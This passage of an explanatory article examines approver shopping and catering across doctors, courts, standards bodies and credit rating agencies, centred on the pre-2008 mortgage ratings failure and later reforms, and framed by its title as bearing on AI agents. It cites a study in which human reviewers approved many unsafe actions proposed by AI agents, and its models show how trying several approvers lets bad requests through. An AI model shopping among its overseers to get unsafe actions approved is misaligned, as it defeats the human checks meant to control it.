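# Approver shopping: how applicants pick the most lenient credit rater, regulator, judge or ethics board, and what it means for AI agents

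## What approver shopping is and why it makes approval less informative

People who need permission can often choose whom to ask. Two doctors may refuse to prescribe a patient a sedative before a third agrees, and the pharmacist who fills the prescription may not know about the refusals. Health researchers call this doctor shopping. *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* describes a version in which patients collect overlapping prescriptions for the same drug from several doctors, so that the total dose exceeds what any one of them prescribed. This works because no prescriber knows about the others.

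The patient here is an applicant, meaning a person, firm or AI agent that needs permission, certification or a favourable verdict. Each doctor is an approver, meaning anyone whose approval is valid. Other approvers include rating agencies, regulators, judges, ethics boards, auditors and managers with authority to sign off. Approver shopping is choosing among valid approvers, or among their verdicts, by how favourable they are.

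Lawyers call the practice forum shopping, and financial economists call it rating shopping. Both terms are usually pejorative. Juenger, in *Forum Shopping, Domestic and International*, observed that lawyers, judges and academics mostly use the legal term to accuse a litigant of exploiting the rules unfairly, yet the practice remains popular and not everyone condemns it. Opinion can depend on fine distinctions. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026), for example, treats choosing a court as accepted strategy but criticizes choosing the individual judge.

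### How applicants get a softer verdict

The patient with the sedative was choosing among verdicts, which means asking several approvers and using only the most favourable answer. This can work even if no approver does anything wrong. *Models of Forum Shopping*, a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how this happens in courts. Suppose every judge is fair and applies the law, but the law is complicated enough for two fair judges to reach different answers. If plaintiffs can pick their judge, outcomes will lean towards plaintiffs even though no judge is biased towards them. The problem is that judges differ and one side picks among them, so asking whether the judges are biased would miss it.

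An applicant who already knows how the approvers differ, perhaps from their past decisions or from gossip, can go straight to the one likely to be most lenient. This may take only one request, and it leaves no record of refusals.

Catering is when an approver loosens its own standards to win or keep applicants. The temptation is greatest when the approver's income comes from the applicants it judges. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering*, distinguished catering by credit raters from pure shopping, in which raters hold to their standards and the applicant selects among them. They also noted that the two overlap, since approvers feel pressure to loosen their standards only where applicants can take their business elsewhere. Making every request for a rating public removes the harm from shopping if raters keep their standards, because investors can compare the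 ratings an issuer asked for with those it published. It does much less about catering, where there may be no refusals to count.

Approvers can also compete for applicants by helping them hide bad results, without changing their own standards. In 2009 the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, began letting American students send colleges only some of their scores. The rival ACT already had a similar policy. *Fear of Rejection* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) quotes Stanford's head of admissions asking whether the College Board made the change for students or because it was worried about market share.

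### When shopping pays

Shopping is worthwhile when five conditions hold. First, there are several valid approvers. Second, they disagree about at least some requests. Third, a single valid approval is enough, whatever other approvers said. Fourth, later approvers and the public never learn of refusals. Fifth, asking takes little money and time and does little harm to the applicant's reputation. The last two conditions matter most to an applicant who collects several verdicts and picks the best one. They matter less to someone who can predict which approver is lenient, because the first request will probably succeed.

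Farhi and colleagues list scientific journals, lenders, universities and underwriters among the institutions that usually do not reveal whom they turned down. Applicants prefer this secrecy, and Farhi and colleagues argue that demanding certifiers gain from it too. When refusals are hidden, anyone with a second-tier certificate might have been rejected by a first-tier certifier, and that suspicion makes the first-tier certificate worth more.

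### What a yes is worth

Suppose that half of all requests are good, that each approver passes 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones, and that approvers make their errors independently. These approval rates are not far from what people achieve in practice, though 20% is if anything too low. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed actions proposed by AI agents. They approved 86% to 92% of the harmless requests and 24% to 55% of the unsafe ones, depending on the design of the approval screen.

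If an approver assigned by lot, rota or fixed rule passes 90 out of 100 good requests and 20 out of 100 bad ones, then 90 of the 110 approved requests are good. An approved request is therefore 82% likely to be good.

Now suppose the applicant can try up to five approvers and stop at the first yes. A bad request fails only if all five refuse it, which happens with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so it passes about 67% of the time. Nearly every good request also passes, so an approved request now has only a 60% chance of being good. In general, if each approver passes a request with probability p and the applicant may ask n of them, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

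| Approvers the applicant may try | Good requests that pass | Bad requests that pass | Chance that an approved request is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 53% |

As the number of approvers grows, the last column falls towards 50%, the share of requests that were good before anyone checked. At 50%, an approval gives no information about whether a request is good.

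Much of the damage comes from hidden refusals. An observer who knew that a request had been refused once before it was approved would put the chance that it was good at 36%. If it had been refused four times before approval, the chance would be about 0.1%. An observer who sees only the approval has to average over all the possible histories, which gives 60%.

The same formula appears in organisation theory. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled an organisation in which a project rejected by one unit passes to another, until some unit approves it or all have refused. Nobody in their model is shopping. The units share the same aims, and bad projects slip through because of the rule alone. Their analysis also shows when such a rule is sensible: extra chances rescue good projects as well as bad ones, so a better pool of projects justifies more units.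 In the example above, a second approver rescues 9 more of every 100 good requests and lets through 16 more of every 100 bad ones. If the two kinds of error are equally costly, the second chance is worth having only when more than 64% of requests are good. For a third chance the threshold is about 93%. (A rule that demanded two or more approvals would trade the errors the other way.)

Sah and Stiglitz's model also helps to explain why it matters whether each attempt carries a fee or delay. With five approvers available, a good request takes 1.1 attempts on average and a bad one takes 3.4, so the fee or delay falls mainly on bad requests.

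Applicants can also shop by choosing the most lenient approver at the start. Suppose half of all requests are good, and the five approvers each pass 90% of the good ones but pass 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the bad ones. Applicants who know this will go to the most lenient approver, whose approval means a 75% chance that the request is good. Approval loses less information this way than when applicants make five tries, but a register of refusals would contain little evidence of the shopping because nobody needs to seek a second opinion. Catering, in which approvers relax their standards to attract applicants, also affects applicants who never shopped. If competition leads every approver to pass 40% of bad requests, approval by even an assigned approver means only a 69% chance that the request is good.

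All of this assumes that approvers' errors are independent, but real approvers share training, guidance and blind spots. If the five always agreed, asking all of them would achieve no more than asking one. A standard measure for partial agreement is the effective number of independent opinions, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the approvers' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models judging how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. By a similar estimate, panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset.

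Kohli studied majority votes, so these numbers are only a rough guide to a rule that requires just one yes. Suppose that the five approvers in effect share a single judgment in 40% of cases and judge independently in the other 60%, which gives a correlation of 0.4. A bad request then has a 48% chance of getting a yes instead of 67%, and a request that gets a yes has a 67% chance of being good instead of 60%. Correlated errors therefore partly protect against shopping, although they make a voting panel less reliable. Five such approvers are still no improvement on a single approver, because a mistake they all share gets through on the first attempt.

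### When the audience discounts soft approvers

People who rely on an approval often know a good deal about where it came from, though we have assumed so far that they know nothing. An economist reading a paper, for example, knows which journal accepted it and has a view about the journal. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) worked out what applicants do when their audience knows who approved them. Their main example is a company that wants an industry to adopt its technology and can seek endorsement from any of several standards bodies. A tougher approver is less likely to say yes, but its approval persuades more people.

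Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the model in a compact form. Users gain a + b + c from adopting the technology. Here a is its publicly known appeal, b is hidden quality that neither the company nor the users can observe, and c stands for concessions to users, such as cheap patent licences. The company's profit π falls as its concessions rise. Each approver cares about the users' gain plus α times the company's profit, so that α measures how soft the approver is. The game then has three steps:

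1. The company picks an approver and a level of concessions.
2. The approver learns b, and endorses the technology if a + b + c + απ is at least zero.
3. Users, who know how soft the approver is but do not know b, adopt the technology if the endorsement leads them to expect a gain of at least zero.

The company does best by picking the most lenient approver whose endorsement users will still act on. In a made-up example with no concessions and a profit of 1, b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the proposal has slightly negative known appeal, a = −0.3. An approver who endorsed everything would persuade nobody, because users would expect to lose 0.3. An approver with α = 0, who cares only about users, would endorse the proposal 35% of the time. The company's best choice is an approver with α = 0.7, who endorses whenever b exceeds −0.4. That happens 70% of the time, and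 users who see the endorsement expect exactly to break even. For a weaker proposal, with a = −0.6, the best choice drops to α = 0.4 and the chance of endorsement to 40%.

Weak proposals therefore go to tougher approvers, and in the full model they also make larger concessions. This follows when the audience can see who approved a proposal and adjusts for how lenient that approver is. Lerner and Tirole also argued that regulating the choice of approver could not improve matters for mildly attractive proposals, and that partial regulation would reduce social welfare for attractive ones. The users in the made-up case might be less satisfied, because although their scepticism keeps them from losing on average, the company has chosen an approver soft enough to leave them no expected gain.

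Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on 59 standards bodies. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to the companies proposing technologies, based on its type, membership, voting rule and age, and from 0 to 2 for the concessions it required. Friendlier bodies tended to require fewer concessions (correlation −0.53), as the theory predicts. The correlation was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, which also fits the theory, because the prediction depends on applicants having a wide choice. The support is moderate because the friendliness score is a simple sum of four yes-or-no items, as the researchers acknowledge, and comparing rulebooks does not show individual companies choosing a body.

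The model also assumes that each applicant tries only once. Farhi and colleagues allowed a second try and let certifiers hide refusals, and found conditions under which applicants start with the toughest certifier and work down, much as academics do with journals. If buyers suspect that second-tier certificates belong to products the first tier rejected, sellers have more reason to try the first tier first, which confirms the suspicion. Requiring disclosure of refusals helps sellers in this model, but its effect on buyers is ambiguous. Buyers end up knowing less about quality, probably because more sellers go directly to the second tier when refusals are public, so fewer products face the demanding test.

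*Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) offers some evidence of how sceptical real audiences are. In its laboratory market, when certification was available but neither seller disclosed any, purchases fell sharply, to below their level in a market with no certification. Buyers evidently took silence as bad news. But where product quality was generally higher, they bought more than 90% of the time whether or not sellers disclosed anything, so scepticism may well be weakest when quality is generally high.

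### Signals and licences

The restraint in Lerner and Tirole's model works only when approval is a signal that an audience interprets and can discount. Many approvals are instead legal licences, which, if valid, have the same force whoever grants them. A search warrant from a lenient judge authorises the same search as one from a strict judge, and a bank charter permits banking whichever regulator issued it. The applicant then has no reason to seek credibility by choosing a tougher approver, so the most lenient one available is the best choice.

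Some approvals serve as both evidence and a licence. Investors may discount a credit rating from a lax agency, but a rule that allows a fund to hold any bond with a sufficiently high rating applies even if the agency is lax. In the worked example, an audience that knows about the shopping can lower its trust in an approval from 82% to 60% and act accordingly. But if the approval is a licence, the bad requests go ahead whatever anyone believes about them.

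### Innocent reasons for choosing

Applicants often have good reasons to prefer one approver to another. A specialist regulator may understand an unusual business better, and one ethics board may take weeks when a busier one takes months. Sometimes only one authorised manager is at work. The Hong Kong patients interviewed for *Seeing a doctor is just like having a date* chose doctors near their offices and changed them when they changed jobs. One found that her usual doctor had closed by the time she left work. The study counts all this as doctor shopping, although it had nothing to do with leniency.

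This makes shopping hard to prove, because the obvious measure, how many approvers someone has consulted, doesn't show why they consulted them. Researchers have had to pick cut-offs. *Exploring Opioid Prescription Patterns and Overdose Rates in South Carolina (2017–2021)* uses at least four prescribers and four dispensers within a year, since the state's prescription data do not label the behaviour. *Doctor-Shopping Behaviors among Traditional Chinese Medicine Users in Taiwan* uses the top 2.5% of patients by number of doctors seen, which for traditional medicine means five or more. A cut-off of around five doctors would be useless for Western medicine in Taiwan, where nearly half of patients see more than five a year.

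Approval rates are not much better as evidence. In the worked example, an approver who receives equal numbers of good and bad requests approves 55% of them. If 80% of the requests are good, the same approver approves 76% while applying the same standards. So a high approval rate may indicate leniency, or it may mean that good applicants prefer that approver for its expertise. Distinguishing these explanations requires similar requests that went to different approvers, or a record of how the approved requests turned out. Griffin and colleagues used outcomes to examine cases where rating agencies departed from their own models. Securities with upward adjustments should have done better afterwards if the agencies had legitimate reasons for the adjustments, and worse if the agencies were matching a competitor to keep business.

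## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

In the mortgage boom that ended in 2007, the applicants were banks selling securities made from home loans. The approvers were credit rating agencies, which grade debt by how likely it is to be repaid in full. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had about 80% of the market, and Fitch was third. The highest grade is AAA, and one step on the scale, for example from BBB to BBB-, is called a notch.

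### How pools of loans became AAA securities

A bank could turn risky loans into highly rated securities in a few steps:

1. It gathered many loans into a pool and sold investors securities that paid out from the borrowers' repayments.
2. It divided these securities into tranches, ranked by who gets paid first. Losses fall on the lowest tranche until nothing is left of it, and only then on the next one up.
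3. Rating agencies graded each tranche. The top tranches were safer than the average loan in the pool, and typically 70% to 85% of a deal received AAA.
4. Banks also bought tranches from many such deals, pooled them and divided the new pool in the same way. The result was a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a name that also covers pools of corporate loans and bonds.

According to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010), these kinds of securities made up over $11 trillion of the American bond market by December 2008, about 35% of the total. More than half of those that Moody's rated had a AAA rating.

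Buyers wanted high ratings partly because regulators used them. Banks, insurers and brokers had to hold an amount of capital that depended on the ratings of their assets, and pension funds faced limits on what they could buy. A fund that could not buy B-rated company loans could buy the AAA tranche of a pool of such loans, and it earned more interest than on an AAA corporate bond. The AAA rating allowed the fund to buy the tranche even if the fund doubted that the rating was accurate.

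Regulation doesn't fully explain why investors wanted AAA securities in particular. Money market funds, for instance, could hold securities in any of the three highest rating categories. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors sorted assets by rule of thumb and treated only AAA as free of risk.

### Issuer-pays and the dropped agency

Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the issuers of the debt instead. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) mentions the usual explanation that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share purchased reports. The new arrangement, known as issuer-pays, is the credit-rating form of applicant-pays. A new rating for an average-sized CDO cost about $500,000.

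The bank arranging a sale would propose a structure to an agency and receive a private preliminary opinion. If the bank disliked the opinion, it could argue, change the deal or go to another agency. Griffin and colleagues report that the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract, and the public would never learn the agency's opinion. Changing the deal could also hide a bad opinion, since that opinion no longer applied to the security on sale. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but the bank could tell one agency what another had offered.

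Two former managers at Moody's described the pressure to the official inquiry into the crisis. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the group rating CDOs of this kind, said he had managed to refuse only one deal, a particularly questionable one. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said banks readily threatened to drop an agency to gain leverage in any dispute.

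Refusals were therefore hidden and asking for a rating cost little, but one approval was often not enough. Kolchinsky's banker needed two AAA ratings because buyers commonly expected two.

### How honest opinions produce inflated ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp asked whether published ratings could be too high even if no agency ever shaded an opinion. In their model a security will pay an unknown amount u, and each agency's rating equals u plus a random error that averages zero. The issuer can buy one or two preliminary ratings and then publish none, one or both. Investors dislike risk, and the price they pay is

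p = (E − ρVx) / r

where E is the payoff they expect after seeing the published ratings, V is their remaining uncertainty, x is the quantity on sale, ρ is their aversion to risk and r is the return on a safe asset.

Publishing a second rating reduces V, which raises the price. But if the second rating is much lower than the first, it also reduces E, and the price may fall. So the issuer publishes both ratings when they are close and hides the lower one when they are far apart. A publication fee gives the issuer another reason to publish only one.

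The size of the bias is easy to work out if the errors follow a normal distribution, are independent and have the same standard deviation, and if the issuer always publishes only the best opinion. The best of two is then too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the best of three by 0.85. If a typical error were one notch, the best of two would overstate quality by about half a notch. When the agencies' errors have a correlation of r, both figures shrink by a factor of √(1 − r):

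| Correlation between the agencies' errors | Average bias, best of two | Average bias, best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Skreta and Veldkamp call a security more complex if ratings of it contain larger errors. Greater complexity spreads the ratings further apart, so an issuer gains more by choosing among them and may prefer to design complex securities. But if ratings are mostly noise, investors ignore them and issuers stop paying for them. The effect of complexity may explain why issuers had been paying for ratings for three decades before anyone worried much about inflated ratings. CDOs built from structured securities, a complex product, grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. In the model, adding more agencies never reduces the bias from shopping and may increase it, because issuers have more ratings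 to choose from.

All this depends on investors taking published ratings at face value. Skreta and Veldkamp defend this assumption by arguing that investors had learned to trust ratings when securities were simpler and would need years of results to notice a change. They accept that if investors fully understood how issuers chose which ratings to publish, they would treat a missing rating as a bad one, so issuers would publish every rating.

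If buyers insist on two AAA ratings and there are only two agencies, a tranche qualifies only if the stricter agency rates it AAA, and the stricter opinion is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. If there are three agencies and the issuer picks the best two ratings, the result depends on the middle opinion, whose error averages zero. Requiring two ratings should therefore remove most of the inflation that shopping causes, provided that the agencies are honest and their errors are independent. Most AAA mortgage securities and CDOs had at least two ratings, and many still failed.

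### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Moody's made 986 downgrades of structured securities in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008. Securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages made up nearly two thirds of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 combined, and AAA tranches made up 31% of those in 2008. The average downgrade also grew, from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 4.7 in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. By comparison, Moody's downgraded 30% of corporate bond issues in 2002, but by only 1.8 notches on average. Benmelech and Dlugosz took this contrast as a sign that the initial ratings of structured securities had been too high.

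The eventual losses were smaller than the downgrades might suggest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed the payments on about 143,000 American mortgage securities that had no government backing. By the end of 2013, those originally rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average. This was far more than anyone should lose on AAA debt, but Ospina and Uhlig still judged the misrating of these securities to be modest. Lower-rated tranches, which made up less than 14% of the market, did much worse, and investors in some groups of them lost nearly everything.

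Ospina and Uhlig did not study CDOs, but they note general agreement that CDOs lost heavily and that their AAA ratings were badly wrong. CDOs built from other structured securities accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion that financial institutions had written down by early 2009, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. Any account of the ratings failure therefore has to explain CDOs above all.

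### Signs of shopping

If issuers hide bad opinions, securities with a single rating should turn out worse than their grade implies, because some of them will have failed to get a second favorable rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this by comparing the original and January 2008 ratings of 30,499 tranches held as collateral by 534 CDOs, which were issued between 2005 and 2007.

After adjusting for tranches' type and age, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that a tranche with one rating was 6 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than one with more ratings. The unadjusted figures show the opposite pattern, with downgrades for 13% of tranches with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three, but tranches with more ratings also tended to be of different types and ages. In a regression that also adjusted for the number of ratings, the increase was about 17 points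 for tranches rated only by S&P and 8 for those rated only by Moody's. Among AAA tranches, the increase for having a single rating was 14 points in one version of the analysis, but smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero in another.

S&P may stand out because its model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made a pool look safer. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals under review, 14 of which only S&P had rated. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, thought this probably reflected shopping. If he was right, issuers didn't need to be turned down by other agencies first, because they could tell from S&P's published criteria that it would be lenient.

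Mortgage securities rated below AAA also showed signs of rating shopping. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) reported that those with one rating lost more than those with several. For corporate bonds, *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2020) estimated how generous each agency tended to be towards each firm compared with other agencies. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the firm, especially if the bonds had only one rating or were hard to assess. Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond.

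The evidence on corporate ratings is mixed. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, in *Tiebreaker Certification and Multiple Credit Ratings*, tested three reasons why a company might want an extra rating: to give investors more information, to shop for a better grade, or to satisfy a regulation. They found support only for the last, and extra ratings added little information about credit quality. This can be consistent with Kronlund's results, since a company that needs another rating to satisfy a regulation still has reason to ask a lenient agency.

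### Shopping or catering

Shopping does not easily explain the AAA failures, because few AAA securities show signs of a missing rating. A study by He and colleagues found that 93% of AAA mortgage securities had two or three AAA ratings, and that the ratings agreed 97% of the time. Griffin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Moody's and S&P had both rated 85% of the AAA debt by value. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, the two agreed on 96% by value.

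Griffin and colleagues tested whether this agreement came from honest agencies reaching the same view or from catering. They first examined performance, because CDOs that satisfied both agencies should do better than those that satisfied only one if the agencies held to their standards. To measure performance without relying on the agencies' own later judgments, the researchers used events of default, which occur when a deal fails a test written into its prospectus, such as paying interest on time.

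CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies did better than those rated by both. Their odds of an event of default were 0.28 times as high, or 0.37 times after adjusting for the interest investors had demanded at the start. The gap came from later deals, since among those issued before about 2005, CDOs with both ratings did as well as the others or slightly better. This result is evidence against pure shopping, but it doesn't establish catering, because only 11% of the CDOs lacked one of the two ratings and they may have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

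The more informative test used 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues could find both agencies' assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57%. In a common model, these assumptions implied AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5%, yet the agencies had nearly always approved the same AAA tranche.

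What closed the gap was adjustment. An agency could approve more AAA debt than its own model supported, and each did so when its rival's view was more generous:

- When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P went about 7% above its own model.
- When S&P's assumptions about the collateral allowed 10% more, Moody's went about 3.5% above its own.

Both agencies later downgraded the deals with the largest adjustments more than the others. If the agencies had made these adjustments for good reasons, those deals should have performed at least as well as the rest. The agency that had originally been more pessimistic about a deal's collateral also tended to downgrade the deal further than its rival did, which suggests that it was returning to its model's original result.

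The evidence on AAA tranches of CDOs therefore favours catering. The regressions do not show what bankers and analysts discussed about any given deal, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for an agency's adjustments to follow its competitor's assumptions and then predict its own downgrades. He and colleagues also attributed the agreement on AAA mortgage securities to catering, but to investors, who could not buy a tranche without multiple AAA ratings. Earlier work by He, Qian and Strahan, summarised by Griffin and colleagues, also points to catering, because it found that large issuers received more favourable ratings on mortgage securities that later did worse. Large issuers bring repeat business, so an agency has more to lose by offending them.

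Griffin and colleagues' results seem to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz's, but the two teams studied different securities over different periods. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside CDOs, and their ratings data end in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves and followed the ratings until June 2010. Shopping may have been more common for the lower-rated securities inside CDOs, and catering more common for the AAA securities made from them, the same division that He and colleagues found in mortgage securities.

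### What investors noticed

Investors were less naive than Skreta and Veldkamp assumed, at least about missing ratings. Kronlund found that corporate bonds with ratings biased upwards were more likely to default, but that buyers demanded higher yields on them. A study by He and colleagues found that yields predicted losses on mortgage securities with one rating but not on those with several. Larger issuers had to offer higher yields on their mortgage securities despite favourable ratings.

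In CDOs, the same suspicion misled investors. They demanded 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA debt that only one of the two main agencies had rated, presumably because they thought the other had turned it down. At the lower figure, a second rating was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, three times its cost. But deals with two ratings did worse than deals with one. Investors would have done better to worry about the agencies' adjustments, which had no detectable effect on yields. Unlike a missing rating, an adjustment was visible only to someone with the agency's model and its inputs.

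### Errors the agencies shared

Shopping and catering both depend on differences between agencies. The main rival explanation is that the agencies all made the same mistake. The leading candidate for that mistake is misjudging default correlation, the tendency of loans to go bad together.

Correlation matters so much because of how tranches work. Griffin and colleagues describe the method that Moody's used for the CDOs in their sample, which replaces the real pool with a smaller number of imaginary assets that default independently. The more closely related the real assets are, the smaller that number should be. Take a made-up pool in which each asset has a 10% chance of default, nothing is recovered after a default, and the AAA tranche loses money only if more than 30% of the pool defaults:

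| Independent assets assumed | Average share that defaults | Chance that the AAA tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 8.1% |

The average loan is equally risky in every row. An analyst who treats the pool as 20 independent assets when it behaves like 5 will understate the risk to the AAA tranche by a factor of more than 30, even with exactly the right average default rate. Adding more loans doesn't help if they all depend on the same thing, such as national house prices. S&P simulated the value of the whole pool using a chosen set of correlations, so its results could have the same kind of error.

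CDOs made from mortgage securities were especially exposed to house prices. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that on average 70% of their collateral was tied directly to housing and another 19% consisted of other CDOs, many of which also held housing debt. About three quarters of the collateral dated from 2005 and 2006. Even a pool of 150 securities might therefore be one large bet on house prices. Because these securities were themselves tranches, a mistake about correlation in their original ratings carried over into the CDO and grew.

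Benmelech and Dlugosz call overreliance on such models one of the main causes of the ratings disaster. They support this mostly with industry documents and expert testimony, and they do not estimate how many downgrades it caused. But their data provide a strong argument for it. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rated some tranches, so the issuers of those tranches cannot have dropped any of the three. The agencies had still downgraded 22% of these tranches by January 2008. Hidden refusals cannot explain those downgrades, which leaves catering, shared error and bad luck as possible causes.

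### How much shopping can explain

Benmelech and Dlugosz concluded that shopping may have played a role, but that it was not clear whether it had led to the collapse, because most tranches had two or three ratings. Their numbers can be used to estimate roughly what share of downgrades came from the simplest kind of shopping, in which the issuer publishes one rating and hides the rest. About 1,860 of the rated tranches had a single rating. If that raised the chance of a downgrade by 7.5 percentage points, it accounts for about 140, or 3%, of the 4,938 tranches downgraded by January 2008. Applying the 17-point figure for S&P alone to every single-rated tranche gives about 6%. The share would probably be smaller for CDOs, because fewer than 1% of the CDO tranches in the sample had only one rating.

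This estimate leaves out issuers who dropped one agency and published the other two. It also stops before the worst of the downgrades. Still, the published ratings differed too little for the choice among them to matter much. S&P and Moody's gave the same rating to 70% of the tranches that both had rated, and the other gaps were mostly small, so always taking the better of the two would have gained an issuer at most a quarter of a notch over their average. The typical downgrade in 2008 was more than five notches. (The opinions that issuers suppressed must have been further apart, and catering had already narrowed the differences among those they published.)

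Catering probably did more damage, because it affected the AAA tranches of CDOs, where much of the money was lost. Its direct effect was also limited, because the agencies' assumptions implied AAA tranches that differed in size by about a tenth, and adjustments closed part of that gap. If both agencies had stuck to their models, AAA tranches would have been somewhat smaller, but the models would still have underestimated the chance of a national fall in house prices. Shared error therefore looks like the largest of the three causes, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

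Competition may also have shaped the agencies' models. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that agencies may have raced to build models that would produce high ratings at the lowest cost. Moody's changed its method for CDOs of structured securities in 2004. Arturo Cifuentes, a structured finance specialist, told the Senate in 2008 that the new assumptions appeared more relaxed than the old ones, but warned that his calculation was far from conclusive. If agencies chose lenient assumptions to keep clients, some of the error they shared came from catering to those clients, and the freedom to shop for ratings accounts for more of the collapse than can be seen by comparing the agencies with each other.

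## Credit ratings after 2008: the reforms and insurers' private ratings

*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) observed that most scholars and regulators put the rating agencies' failures at the centre of the financial crisis. Congress responded with reforms in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Several measures from these years targeted the conditions that let banks shop for ratings, but none took away the issuer's right to choose and pay the agency.

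### Publishing refusals and inviting outside opinions

The simplest remedy for hidden refusals is to publish them. In June 2008 Moody's, S&P and Fitch agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for reviewing a mortgage deal even if the bank then hired another agency, and to list publicly the deals they had reviewed. A European Union law of 2009 requires similar lists. Investors can learn from them that a bank approached an agency and went elsewhere, but not what the agency thought of the deal. In October 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring issuers to disclose the preliminary ratings they had received, but it never adopted the rule. Even full disclosure would have done little about catering, which probably did more damage before 2008 than shopping did.

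SEC Rule 17g-5, as amended in 2009, tried to bring in opinions that the issuer had not bought:

1. An agency hired to rate a structured security lists the deal on a password-protected website open to other registered agencies.
2. The bank arranging the deal posts everything it gives the hired agency on a similar site.
3. Any other registered agency can use this data to publish an unsolicited rating.

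A lenient rating would then appear next to a stricter one. In practice, agencies published very few unsolicited ratings. Nobody pays for them, analysing a complex pool is expensive, and an agency that embarrasses a bank may not be hired for that bank's next deal.

### Taking ratings out of regulation

Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other measures of credit risk. Bank regulators did this in their capital rules, and the SEC did it for money market funds. Once ratings are removed from a rule, a lenient AAA no longer qualifies a security for better treatment under it, although investors can still use the rating as evidence of credit risk.

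Ratings are hard to replace. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that after regulators removed capital requirements for life insurers' mortgage securities, insurers held on to downgraded securities more than before, especially if they were short of capital. US states regulate insurance, and Dodd-Frank's instruction did not bind them. They still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs for most bonds.

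### Why nobody adopted assignment

Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change, which the Senate passed in May 2010 by 64 votes to 35. A board made up mostly of investor representatives would have chosen which agency gave each structured security its initial rating, perhaps by lot or rotation. Issuers could still have bought more ratings but could not have hidden the assigned one.

House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study. The final law required the SEC to examine assignment and then set up a system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. In a December 2012 report, SEC staff endorsed no system but recommended a public roundtable. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 and adopted no rule afterward.

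Critics of the plan had some serious points. The board would have to judge agencies' accuracy years before most losses appeared. Guaranteed work might weaken an agency's reason to do it well, and investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement. Assignment would also have done nothing about errors that all the agencies shared, which were probably the largest cause of the 2008 failures. These are reasons to doubt how much it would achieve, but they do not show that it would fail to reduce shopping, and the SEC never ran a trial. (Assignment did get a randomised test among environmental auditors in Gujarat.)

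### Ratings that outsiders never see

A private letter rating is a credit rating that an agency shows only to the issuer and a limited group of investors, usually under a confidentiality agreement. American life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated assets in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, about 12% of their bond portfolios. More than 80% of the private ratings they use come from small and mid-sized agencies such as Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, according to SEC figures quoted in SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

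These ratings matter because they determine how much capital insurers must hold. State regulators coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sorts bonds into risk categories called designations. A rating from a registered agency translates automatically into a designation, and each designation has a percentage charge. The insurer multiplies the bond's book value by that percentage to calculate the capital it must hold against the bond, before a later adjustment for diversification.

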